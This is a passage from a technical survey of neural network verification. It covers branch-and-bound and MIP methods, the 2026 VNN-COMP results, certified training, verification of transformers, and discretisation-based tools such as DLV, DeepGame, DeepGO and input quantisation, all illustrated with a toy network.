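Splitting on all three units cuts the range at 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34. The margin is linear on each of the four pieces, with minima of 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Only four of the eight possible on/off patterns occur, because the units switch on in order as x rises.

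The same split gives a proof if the correct class scores 1.5 instead of 0.5. The first bound is then −42.72, which is inconclusive, but the bound on each side of x = 0.33 is 0.5, so the verifier proves the property with three bound calculations.

Fixing a unit helps only if the verifier also uses what the fixed state implies about the input. Bound propagation minimises over the whole box, from 0 to 1. If it replaced the middle unit with zero and changed nothing else, the original network's bound would become 0.5 − 134x, which falls to −133.5 at x = 1. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for the multipliers that correct this. The verifier adds β(x − 0.33) to the bound, where β ≥ 0. This term is never positive when the middle unit is off, so the bound stays valid there. Setting β to 134 cancels the terms in x and brings the bound back to −43.72. The rest of the improvement, to −0.5, comes from recomputing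 the other two units' limits now that x is at most 0.33.

### Where to split

A verifier can instead split the input box. This is simple and works with any activation function, but it can waste effort. Linear bounds prove the toy network robust on [0.5, 1] without splitting, but a verifier that uses interval propagation and repeated halving must cut that range into 256 pieces before every bound is positive.

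Input splitting also works poorly when there are many coordinates. Halving each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates once produces 2³⁰⁷² boxes. It works better on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have only five inputs. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

The order of the splits also matters, because each split creates two problems and an uninformative one can double the work without improving either bound. Verifiers use heuristics to choose which unit to split. A poor choice slows verification but does not affect soundness.

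An ordinary verifier computes a bound after every split, even when it will probably need several more splits before the bound becomes positive. Ren and colleagues' tool, BMiner, tries to skip some of these computations by fixing several units at once and checking whether the resulting subproblem is provable. If it is, BMiner searches back for the earliest split that would have been enough. This works best if the bound keeps rising as more units are fixed. It usually does, but it can fall because α,β-CROWN optimises its slopes afresh for each subproblem. In tests on five networks, the bound never fell along 72% to 99% of the paths through α,β-CROWN's search trees. On 500 problems, BMiner reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

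### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Two older complete methods organise the same case analysis differently. Guy Katz and colleagues introduced one of them, Reluplex, in 2017. It extends the simplex method for linear programs, treating each ReLU's input and output as separate variables. It first finds values that satisfy all the linear equations, then repairs the ReLUs whose output does not match their input. It splits a unit into its two states only when repeated repairs have failed, so it can often settle a question without splitting most of the units.

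Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z between l and u and output a, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 0 forces the output to zero, and d = 1 forces it to equal z. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle from the previous section. A general-purpose solver begins with this relaxation and branches on the values of d, so it too performs branch and bound. Tight limits l and u shrink the triangles and leave fewer units unstable. α,β-CROWN still uses this approach on smaller networks, after first tightening the limits by bound propagation.

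NeuralSAT borrows another idea from logic solvers. When a combination of unit states leads to a dead end, NeuralSAT records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

### When splitting need not end

Splitting on ReLUs eventually ends because there are finitely many units, but an input box can be halved forever. Suppose the toy network's correct class scores exactly 1. The lowest margin is then zero, at x = 0.33, and since a tie counts as a failure, this point is the only counterexample. Halving never cuts the range exactly at 0.33, so one piece always contains the point in its interior, and the bound on that piece is never positive. The search therefore never ends unless an attack tries exactly x = 0.33.

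Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, dealt with this by weakening completeness slightly. Their verifier, Charon, first runs a gradient-based attack on a box of inputs. If the attack fails, Charon tries a proof with intervals or zonotopes, and if the proof fails, it splits the box and repeats the process on both parts. In the version with guaranteed termination, Charon stops and returns an input whenever the attack finds a margin of at most δ, a small positive number that the user chooses.

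The guarantee needs two conditions. Every split must reduce the size of the parts by at least a fixed factor, and the computed output range must shrink in proportion to the region. In the toy network, interval propagation on a piece of width w gives a bound at most 400w below the margin at any point in the piece. Charon stops if the attack finds a point with a margin of δ = 0.01 or less. Otherwise, the point it finds has a margin above 0.01, so the bound must be positive once w is below 0.000025, and 16 halvings of the original range are enough.

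This property is called δ-completeness. A "proved" verdict still means that the margin is positive everywhere, but a reported failure may be a point where the network is right by no more than δ. There may be no real counterexample near that point. For example, if the correct class scored 1.005, the toy network would be robust with a smallest margin of 0.005, yet Charon could return x = 0.33. Running the network there would show that it classifies the point correctly, but would not prove that the network is robust.

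Anderson and colleagues also used 12 ACAS Xu problems to train Charon to choose its bounding method and its splits. They report that it solved 2.6 times as many of the 602 test problems as ReluVal, an earlier input-splitting verifier, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

### Why the worst case is hard

In the paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A linear program can quickly confirm a counterexample given its pattern of on and off units, but finding that pattern is at least as hard as 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a formula satisfies every clause, where a clause has a form such as "A or not B or C".

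The competition benchmark SAT ReLU consists of networks built from such formulas. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, each with 2 to 100 variables, and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. The following construction has exactly these dimensions.

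Let each input range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause "A or not B or C", add the unit

ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C) = ReLU(B − A − C).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let the first output, y₁, be 1 minus the sum of all the clause units. Then y₁ equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.

Inputs between 0 and 1 would break the encoding. For example, setting every input to 0.5 makes every clause unit zero, so even an unsatisfiable formula would appear to have a solution. The remaining units prevent this through a second output, y₂, which sums ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) over all inputs x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so y₂ ≤ 0 only when every input is 0 or 1. The inputs can therefore give y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

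A verifier that was fast on every such network would solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Whether such a verifier can exist is the open P versus NP question, so NP-completeness does not prove that verification must be slow.

A single input is enough to refute a property, but a proof by branch and bound is a tree of solved subproblems, which can be exponentially large. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs of "unsat" verdicts as a long-term goal for the competition, but its 2026 rules did not require them.

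NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the difficulty of a particular problem also depends on how the network is written. The benchmark Relusplitter rewrites an existing network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove.

### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition tests these methods on problems of practical size. In 2026 its regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. Each team chose one of three rented machines of equal cost, and the time limits within most benchmarks added up to six hours or less. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received proportionally fewer, so the maximum total was 2,400.

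| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Recorded as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
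| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. It had also won in 2025, when, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third in a field of seven.

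Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the new runner-up, a verifier called Vibecheck, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor. It settled only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which draws on years of research by several groups. The organisers recorded no incorrect results from Vibecheck, although the track included a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. This is encouraging but does not prove that its code is sound.

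SuperSimple, a baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them settles the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison exaggerates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and several benchmarks leave out instances that CROWN can prove by itself. Still, simple attacks find most of the counterexamples in the competition, while most of the proofs need more than one round of bounds.

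Some entries in the "proved" column are not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and reports "unsat" if the extremes it finds satisfy the property. Its developer describes these verdicts, which are generalisations from samples, as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition gives them the same points as proofs unless another tool finds a counterexample.

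### Training networks that are easier to verify

Much of the progress in certified accuracy has come from changing the networks. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of error, on each training example. Certified training instead tries to reduce the worst loss in a ball around the example. The exact worst loss is too hard to compute at every step, so the training program uses interval propagation to calculate an upper bound. This bound depends on the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it like any other loss. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) notes that interval propagation underlies most certified training.

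Training on the interval bound alone tends to reduce ordinary accuracy, because it penalises networks that are robust but hard to analyse with intervals. MTL-IBP, a 2024 method, therefore minimises a weighted average of this upper bound and the loss at an input found by an attack. Giving more weight to the attack loss usually preserves more accuracy, but it makes the bounds looser and gives a complete verifier more work.

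Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six image classifiers on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time in about 5% of cases. The table shows those results for each network on 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts, assuming the verifier decided every other case.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
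|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 32.36% |

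An image that timed out could be robust or have a counterexample, so the true share of correctly classified and robust images for the wide network at 2/255 lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The narrower network has a higher certified accuracy, but its range of 66.04% to 72.62% falls within the wide network's, so the results do not show which of the two is more robust. With a faster verifier, the wide network could have the higher certified accuracy.

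At 8/255 the timeouts matter much less. The narrower network classifies 57.19% of the images correctly. The verifier proves 35.49% robust, leaves 1.34% undecided, and finds a real counterexample near the remaining 20.36%. Better verification could therefore raise the certified accuracy by at most 1.34 percentage points, and any larger gain would require a different network. The network's standard accuracy is also far below the 95% or more that ordinary training reaches on CIFAR-10.

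### How far verification reaches in 2026

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The largest network in the regular track was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its benchmark had only 18 instances, some of which allowed changes to only one pixel. Larger changes make more units unstable, so verifying a large network over a small region around an input can be easier than verifying a small network over a large region. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard bound-propagation programs keep a network's weights and all the coefficients of its bounds on one graphics processor. They adapted techniques from large-scale training to divide this data among several processors.

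Transformers, the architecture behind GPT and most other language models, have attention layers that multiply computed values together and apply softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions. Neither operation consists of finitely many linear pieces, so fixing every unit's state no longer reduces the problem to a linear program. α,β-CROWN can split the range of a smooth function into smaller intervals, which tightens the bounds but does not guarantee an exact answer after finitely many splits.

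The competition's vision transformers are therefore small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, with a simpler operation. The perturbation is only 1/255. The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only a small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

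Work on GPT-type models has so far concentrated on individual layers and other narrower questions. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies simpler networks trained to imitate parts of a language model and make its computation easier to interpret. For individual layers of GPT-2 and other models, Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how much such a replacement can differ from the original. They could not carry a set of input sentences through the whole model, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they built a separate region at each layer from the values that altered sentences produced there. Their proofs cover every point in those regions, but not necessarily every value that the set of input sentences could produce.

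Training made a large difference, as it did with image classifiers. When Ladner and Althoff retrained one replacement network with verification in mind, the proved limit on its error fell by about 90%.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also aims to extend findings about single inputs to whole neighbourhoods. Its experiments range from a transformer with 1,218 parameters to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. The neighbourhoods are balls around the numerical representations of words, the usual choice for transformers. Most points in such a ball do not correspond to any word, so a proof for the whole ball covers inputs that an attacker limited to text could not produce, but it does not cover a synonym whose representation lies outside the ball.

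NeuralSAT's developers published *ZonoGPT* in September 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Even GPT-2 small, released in 2019, is tiny compared with current language models. Long inputs add to the difficulty. Xie and Alanwar observe that sound verifiers for sequence models usually unroll the input one position at a time, so the computation they need grows with its length.

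## Guarantees over discretised inputs

The simplest way to check a property is to run the network on a finite list of inputs and compute the margin at each one. If every margin is positive, this proves that the property holds at every input on the list, but it does not establish whether the property holds at any other input.

The toy network shows that a network can pass a check at every grid point and still be wrong between them. On a grid of spacing 0.1, all eleven points from 0 to 1 have a margin of 0.5, although the network is wrong from 0.325 to 0.335. Halving the spacing to 0.05 still misses the fault, which lies between the grid points 0.3 and 0.35. A grid of spacing 0.02 also misses it, because the spike begins and ends at the grid points 0.32 and 0.34, where the margin is still 0.5.

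### Closing the gaps between grid points

A finite check can prove the property on the whole region if something limits how far the margin can fall between grid points. Let K be a Lipschitz constant of the margin, and let r be the greatest distance from any input in the region to its nearest grid point. If g is the grid point nearest to x, then

h(x) ≥ h(g) − K·r.

Let K be a Lipschitz constant of the margin h, and let every point in the region lie within distance r of a grid point. If every grid point has a margin above K·r, the property holds everywhere in the region. The Lipschitz rule for a single input proves the property within a radius of h(g)/K around each grid point g, and the proof succeeds when the resulting balls cover the region.

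In the toy network K is 100 and the margin at most points is 0.5, so r must be below 0.005 and the spacing below 0.01. The bad inputs form an interval exactly 0.01 long, so a grid that fine always has a point in it and the check correctly fails. If the correct class scored 1.5 instead of 0.5, the network would be right everywhere, and 51 points with a spacing of 0.02 would prove it, because the margin at every grid point would be 1.5, which is greater than K·r = 1. Branch and bound proved the same property with three bound calculations.

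A margin of zero or less at a grid point refutes the property. A margin between zero and K·r is inconclusive, so the verifier has to use a finer grid around that point.

The value of K must itself be proved, because an underestimate can make the guarantee invalid. For example, estimating K from the slopes at the eleven points of the coarse grid would give zero, since the function is flat at all of them, and the coarse grid would then wrongly appear to prove the property. An overestimate is safe but requires a finer grid than necessary. Multiplying the norms of the toy network's layers gives 400, which requires a spacing below 0.0025.

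### How the grid grows with dimension

A grid with ten values per coordinate has 100,000 points for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu aircraft network and 10⁷⁸⁴ points for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Larger margins allow wider spacing, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, unless one ball covers the whole region and no grid is needed.

The value of r also depends on how distance is measured. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) show that for a grid of spacing τ in n dimensions, r is τ/2 in the maximum norm, τ√n/2 in Euclidean distance, and τn/2 in Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes in all coordinates. For an MNIST image, the centre of a grid cell is 14 spacings from the nearest grid point in Euclidean distance and 392 in Manhattan distance. To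 keep r fixed in either of these two distances as n grows, the spacing has to shrink.

### DLV's search

DLV, the tool from *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, searches a finite set of points without using a Lipschitz constant. It explores the region around an image by applying manipulations, which are small changes to the image or to the values in a hidden layer.

1. Choose a starting layer, either the input or a hidden layer, and a region around the values that the image produces there.
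2. Choose a set of manipulations. When DLV selects them itself, each one raises or lowers some of the chosen values by a fixed step.
3. Apply manipulations one after another, in every possible sequence, until each sequence leaves the region. Find the network's class at every point along the way.
4. If the class changes at some point in a hidden layer, look for an image that produces that point, and report it as a counterexample.
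5. If the class never changes, move to the next layer, choose a region and finer manipulations there, and repeat until the output layer.

Each manipulation defines a box with the old point and the new point at opposite corners. Together, the boxes must cover the region, but DLV tests only the two end points of each manipulation. This is enough if every manipulation is minimal, meaning it can't be split into two smaller steps that meet at a point with a different class from both ends. In the toy network, the step from 0.3 to 0.4 is not minimal, because it passes over 0.33. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 is minimal, because the class never changes along it. The paper proves that if all manipulations are minimal, an exhaustive search finds a counterexample whenever the region contains one.

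Minimality therefore depends on the network as well as on the size of the step. To know that a step is minimal, one must already know that no change of class occurs within it, which is what the verifier is meant to determine. The paper says that computing minimal manipulations "is not practical" and relies instead on the discreteness of digital images. A colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so one level is the smallest possible step. An exhaustive search in such steps would be conclusive, but the paper calls this impractical too.

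This argument from discreteness applies to the input layer, but in the MNIST experiments DLV started in the first hidden layer, where it changed neuron values in steps of 1. The values that real images produce there need not differ by multiples of 1.

### Refinement from layer to layer

When DLV moves to a deeper layer, it can try points that it skipped before. It must choose the new manipulations so that a sequence of them reproduces each manipulation of the previous layer. A single step in one layer then becomes several smaller steps in the next, with new points between them.

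DLV's developers illustrate this with a network that decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. The region they checked extended 1 in each direction from the input (3.59, 1.11). In the input layer, DLV tried nine points, the centre and eight around it. All had the same class, so DLV reported that the network was safe for that region and those manipulations, even though the boundary between the classes ran through the region. In the first hidden layer, DLV selected two of the 20 neurons, took finer steps, and found a point corresponding to an input with the other class.

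The example shows that refinement can correct a mistaken verdict, but checking a later layer won't necessarily reveal every fault missed at an earlier one. In practice, DLV also relaxes the rule that the smaller steps must end exactly where the larger one did, and lets them end within a chosen distance of that point. The exact rule made the steps so small that the search took too long.

Two further shortcuts limit what DLV searches. It usually works on a small part of a layer, choosing the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average. In one MNIST experiment it used at most 150 of the 21,632 neurons in the first hidden layer. If each neuron's value can rise, fall or stay the same, even 40 neurons give 3⁴⁰ combinations, more than 10¹⁹. DLV therefore divides the neurons into groups, called features, and assumes that the groups are independent, so it can search one at a time. This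 search may miss a counterexample that requires changing two groups together.

DLV found adversarial examples for many more images when it could change more neurons. Its developers tested it on 500 MNIST images, having it follow a single path of manipulations rather than search exhaustively. It found adversarial examples for 52.3% of the images when it could change up to 75 neurons, 79% with up to 150, and 98% with up to 450.

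### The disagreement over DLV

Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, list DLV as sound and complete, with the qualification that if DLV finds no adversarial example, there is none "for the region and the manipulation set considered". Meng and colleagues, by contrast, write that discretisation comes with no guarantee of completeness, and that soundness is hard to secure because it depends on how fine the discretisation is and on the shape of each layer's computation. Their reasoning is clearer on soundness, since the danger they describe is a missed violation, which by their own definitions is a failure of soundness.

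Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) left DLV out of their comparison in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* because they thought that trying only a limited set of perturbations gives no formal guarantee. Bunel and colleagues later called it unsound, meaning that such a method can find counterexamples but cannot rule them out.

Checking discretised inputs guarantees that a whole region is safe only if the class cannot change undetected between neighbouring points. Minimal manipulations rule this out, and so does a Lipschitz constant with large enough margins. For 8-bit images searched in steps of one level, there are no points in between. Without any of these, DLV can report that a continuous region is safe when it is not, as the input-layer check in the plane did.

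### DeepGame

Three of DLV's four developers were among the team that built DeepGame, a tool that replaces minimality with a Lipschitz condition. Wu and colleagues ask for the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. DeepGame looks for the nearest adversarial example on a grid. The grid is only part of the region, so this distance can never be less than the true one. If the grid is fine enough, it exceeds the true distance by at most r:

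grid distance − r ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ grid distance.

In the toy network, with x₀ = 0.5 and a grid of spacing 0.01, the nearest grid point that the network misclassifies is 0.33, at a distance of 0.17. Since r is 0.005, the maximum safe radius lies between 0.165 and 0.17, and its true value is 0.165. The grid is only just fine enough, because the correctly classified grid points all have a margin of 0.5, equal to K·r. With a spacing of 0.1, the search would find no adversarial example.

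Wu and colleagues' condition, as printed, requires a margin of at least K·r at every grid point, including the misclassified ones. If a boundary between classes crosses the region, some grid point lies within r of the boundary and has a margin of at most K·r, so the condition can hold at that point only if the margin is exactly K·r. The proof needs the condition only at correctly classified grid points, which is a much weaker requirement.

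The other detail is that the proof assumes all the corners of a grid cell belong to the region, but the edge of a ball cuts through some cells. In two dimensions, with Euclidean distance and a ball of radius τ, the point (0.7τ, 0.7τ) is 0.76τ from the nearest grid point inside the ball, whereas the formula gives a maximum of 0.71τ. Including the corners just outside the ball removes the problem.

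DeepGame organises the search as a game between two players. The first chooses a feature, such as a patch of sky in a photograph, and the second changes a value within it, trying to reach an adversarial example with as little change as possible. If the first player helps, perfect play gives the maximum safe radius on the grid. If the first player resists, it gives the robustness of the most robust feature. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, an attacker who may alter any part of an image can change its class with two pixel changes, but one who may alter only the grass needs five.

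The game has too many positions to search completely, so DeepGame keeps an upper and a lower bound on the answer and narrows the gap between them. Every adversarial example it finds gives an upper bound. For the cooperative game, the lower bound comes from A*, a search algorithm that never overestimates the remaining distance. If the search stops early, the gap is wider but the bounds are still valid. They converge on the best answer on the grid, so a lower bound on the true radius still requires subtracting r and using a fine enough grid. Wu and colleagues note that a tight Lipschitz constant is difficult to estimate and work with a chosen spacing instead, so their guarantee holds only if that spacing is fine enough.

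### DeepGO

A uniform grid has the same spacing everywhere, even where the margin is large. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) presents DeepGO, a tool that chooses sample points based on the values it has already found. It searches for the smallest and largest values an output can take, and requires only that the function be Lipschitz continuous with a known constant.

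With one input, this kind of search works as follows. Suppose the verifier has sampled the margin at a and b. Between them, the margin cannot fall below

(h(a) + h(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.

The verifier computes this limit for every gap between neighbouring samples and takes its next sample in the gap with the lowest limit. The smallest sampled value is an upper bound on the true minimum, and the lowest limit is a lower bound. The two bounds converge as the gaps shrink.

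For the toy network on [0, 1], samples at the two ends give a lower bound of −49.5 and an upper bound of 0.5. A sample at 0.5 raises the lower bound to −24.5. The search keeps halving the gaps until it samples 21/64, or about 0.328, where the margin is −0.3125 and the property fails. If the correct class scored 1.5, 65 samples would complete the proof. That is more than the 51 points of the uniform grid, because gaps of 1/32 are slightly too wide and the next halving gives gaps of 1/64. Adaptive sampling saves work when the margin is much larger in some places than in others, but here it is the same everywhere outside the spike.

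DeepGO extends this to several inputs by nesting one search inside another. With two inputs, the outer search varies one, and each of its samples requires a complete inner search over the other. If every search took 65 samples, five inputs would take 65⁵ samples, or about 1.2 billion. The number of neurons affects only the time per run and the value of K, so DeepGO can handle large networks when only a few inputs vary. Huang and colleagues identify the number of perturbed dimensions as DeepGO's main limit.

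### Simulated runs with error boxes

Xiang and colleagues' method also starts from a finite number of runs. It divides the input region into small cells and runs the network at the centre of each. It then calculates, layer by layer, how far the output can move when the input moves anywhere within the cell, and draws a box of that size around the output from that run. The union of these boxes contains every output that the region can produce. If the union contains no unsafe outputs, the property holds throughout the region.

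The method resembles testing because it uses simulation, but the error boxes it calculates make it a proof. Meng and colleagues therefore classify it under layer-by-layer propagation with interval arithmetic, not with DLV under discretisation. It has the same weakness as interval arithmetic, needing cells narrower than 0.0025 in the flat part of the toy network above 0.34.

### Inputs that are finite to begin with

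Sometimes a network will only ever receive inputs from a finite set, and checking all of them then gives a complete guarantee. If a sensor reports the toy network's input to one decimal place, the eleven-point check covers every input the network can receive and shows that it is right on all of them. A verifier for the continuous range still correctly reports a counterexample at 0.33, because that range includes values the sensor never reports. Which check is appropriate depends on how the network will run.

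A proof of robustness over a continuous region covers every digital image in that region, so verifiers for continuous inputs remain sound for digital images. However, their counterexamples may not be digital images. A program can round a counterexample to the nearest pixel levels and run the network again, but if the network classifies the rounded image correctly, the region may still contain another digital image that it misclassifies.

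Enumerating every altered version of a digital image is practical only when very few pixels change. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 levels each, so changing one pixel gives 199,920 new images. Changing two gives about 20 billion, and changing three about 1.3 × 10¹⁵. At a million images per second, checking all two-pixel changes would take five and a half hours, and checking all three-pixel changes about 42 years.

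Text is finite in the same way. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five acceptable choices, counting the original, there are 5¹⁰ versions, or just under 10 million, and a fast classifier could check them all. A twenty-word sentence has almost 10¹⁴ versions, but only 3,121 if at most two words are substituted. The check is exact for the given list of synonyms, but it does not cover paraphrases that change the word order or use a word missing from the list.

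### Rounding the input before the network sees it

An engineer can also make the set of possible inputs finite. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) adds a layer in front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest of a fixed set of values. If f is the original network and q is the rounding function, the new system computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x). The new system can produce only finitely many outputs, so a program can check them all by running the network on each rounded input.

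Jia and Rinard applied this method to networks modelled on ACAS Xu. The designers of the original system had computed a two-gigabyte table of scores for possible manoeuvres, then trained 45 networks totalling 2.4 megabytes to approximate it. Jia and Rinard rounded the inputs to the table's grid, which has 32 distances, 41 angles to the intruder, 41 headings, and four speeds for each aircraft, giving 860,672 states. They could not obtain the original training data, so they generated their own tables and trained two networks, one with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and the other with seven layers of 100.

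The test property, φ₉, requires a "strong left" advisory when an intruder is nearby, even if the previous advisory was "weak right". The table gives verification times in seconds for enumeration and for ReluVal, the input-splitting verifier.

| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal on φ₉ | 0.622 | 171.239 |
| Enumeration of 60 states for φ₉ | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Enumeration of all 860,672 states | 0.384 | 0.866 |

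Jia and Rinard report a speed-up of tens of thousands of times, which fits the 60-state check on the large network. On the small network, the same check was about 300 times faster. The difference in scaling is more informative. Moving to the larger network multiplied ReluVal's time by 275 but the full enumeration's by only 2.3, because enumeration slows only as much as the network itself takes longer to run. The full enumeration can also check any number of properties in the same pass.

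Enumeration also avoids the rounding errors that affect other verifiers, because it runs the deployed program with that program's own arithmetic. The proof therefore applies to the same function that runs on the aircraft. Enumeration needs no special treatment of unusual layers, because it never analyses the network's internals.

The guarantee covers the network with its rounding layer. If the aircraft ran f without that layer, the enumeration would prove nothing about inputs between the grid points. Adding a layer that rounds to one decimal place would make the toy network correct on the whole range, because the layer would never output a value near 0.33. Rounding removes this fault from the system, whereas verifying the original network would have found it. The drawback is that the advice changes in jumps as an input crosses from one grid cell to the next. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations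 in which reading the table this way gave effective advice.

As in DeepGame, the edge of the region needs care. Under Jia and Rinard's definition, a check must include every state that some input within the property's limits rounds to. Their 60 states appear to be only the grid points within those limits. Property φ₉ covers angles from −0.4 to −0.14, but −0.4 rounds to about −0.471, which is outside that range. A complete check of φ₉ would therefore have to include −0.471, although enumerating all states does so automatically.

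Jia and Rinard recommend the method only for networks with few inputs. The full advisory problem has seven inputs, and they enumerated five of them, holding the other two at one setting. Enumerating thousands of pixels with the same grid sizes would be infeasible.

### Finite arithmetic inside the network

Quantisation more often refers to the network's internal arithmetic, where engineers replace floating-point numbers with integers of a few bits to make the network smaller and faster. Rounding to a few bits can change a score much more than floating-point rounding does, so a proof about the original network does not necessarily hold for its quantised version.

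Such a network is hard to verify even though it has finitely many states. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the property is expressed as a formula over fixed-width integers. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes NP and is probably larger. The same problem for a ReLU network over the real numbers is NP-complete, so in this formal sense finite arithmetic may make verification harder.

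Binarised networks are the extreme case of quantisation, in which each neuron outputs one of two values. If the weights are also binary, a neuron switches on when enough of its inputs agree with its weights. A Boolean formula can express this rule exactly, so a logic solver can search for a counterexample without trying every input. Bunel and colleagues count such methods as complete, but omit them from their comparison because they work only for binary activations.

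### From a finite set of sentences to a continuous box

Verifying a text classifier often reverses the usual order, starting with a finite set of sentences and enclosing them in a continuous region. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, each sentence is represented by an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that comes from the language model Sentence-BERT. The benchmark places boxes around groups of embeddings, and the verifier must show that the classifier gives the positive class at every point in a box.

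*ANTONIO* (2023) describes how to build such boxes. A program alters a sentence in ways that should preserve its meaning, computes the embedding of every version, and takes the smallest and largest values in each coordinate as the sides of the box. The experiments use R-U-A-Robot, a collection of questions people ask to find out whether they are talking to a machine.

A proof for the box covers every sentence used to build it and any new sentence whose embedding falls inside. Like the balls around word representations, the box also contains many points that correspond to no real text. A box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, and each corner combines extreme values that may come from different sentences. A failure inside the box refutes the benchmark's property but may not correspond to anything a person could write. A grid check has the opposite weakness, since it can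 pass even when the network fails between grid points.

The box can also leave out a paraphrase that the program did not generate, just as a ball can leave out a synonym. A sentence with a different meaning may fall inside the box, and the proof then guarantees the wrong answer for it.

Better-fitting shapes reduce the empty space. Suppose the embeddings had two coordinates and lay in a narrow diagonal band from (0, 0) to (1, 1). An upright box around them would have an area of about 1, compared with about 0.14 for a rotated box 0.1 wide. *ANTONIO* combines rotation with dimensionality reduction and clustering, which gives separate groups of sentences their own boxes. It also includes methods for retraining the classifier to fit the boxes.

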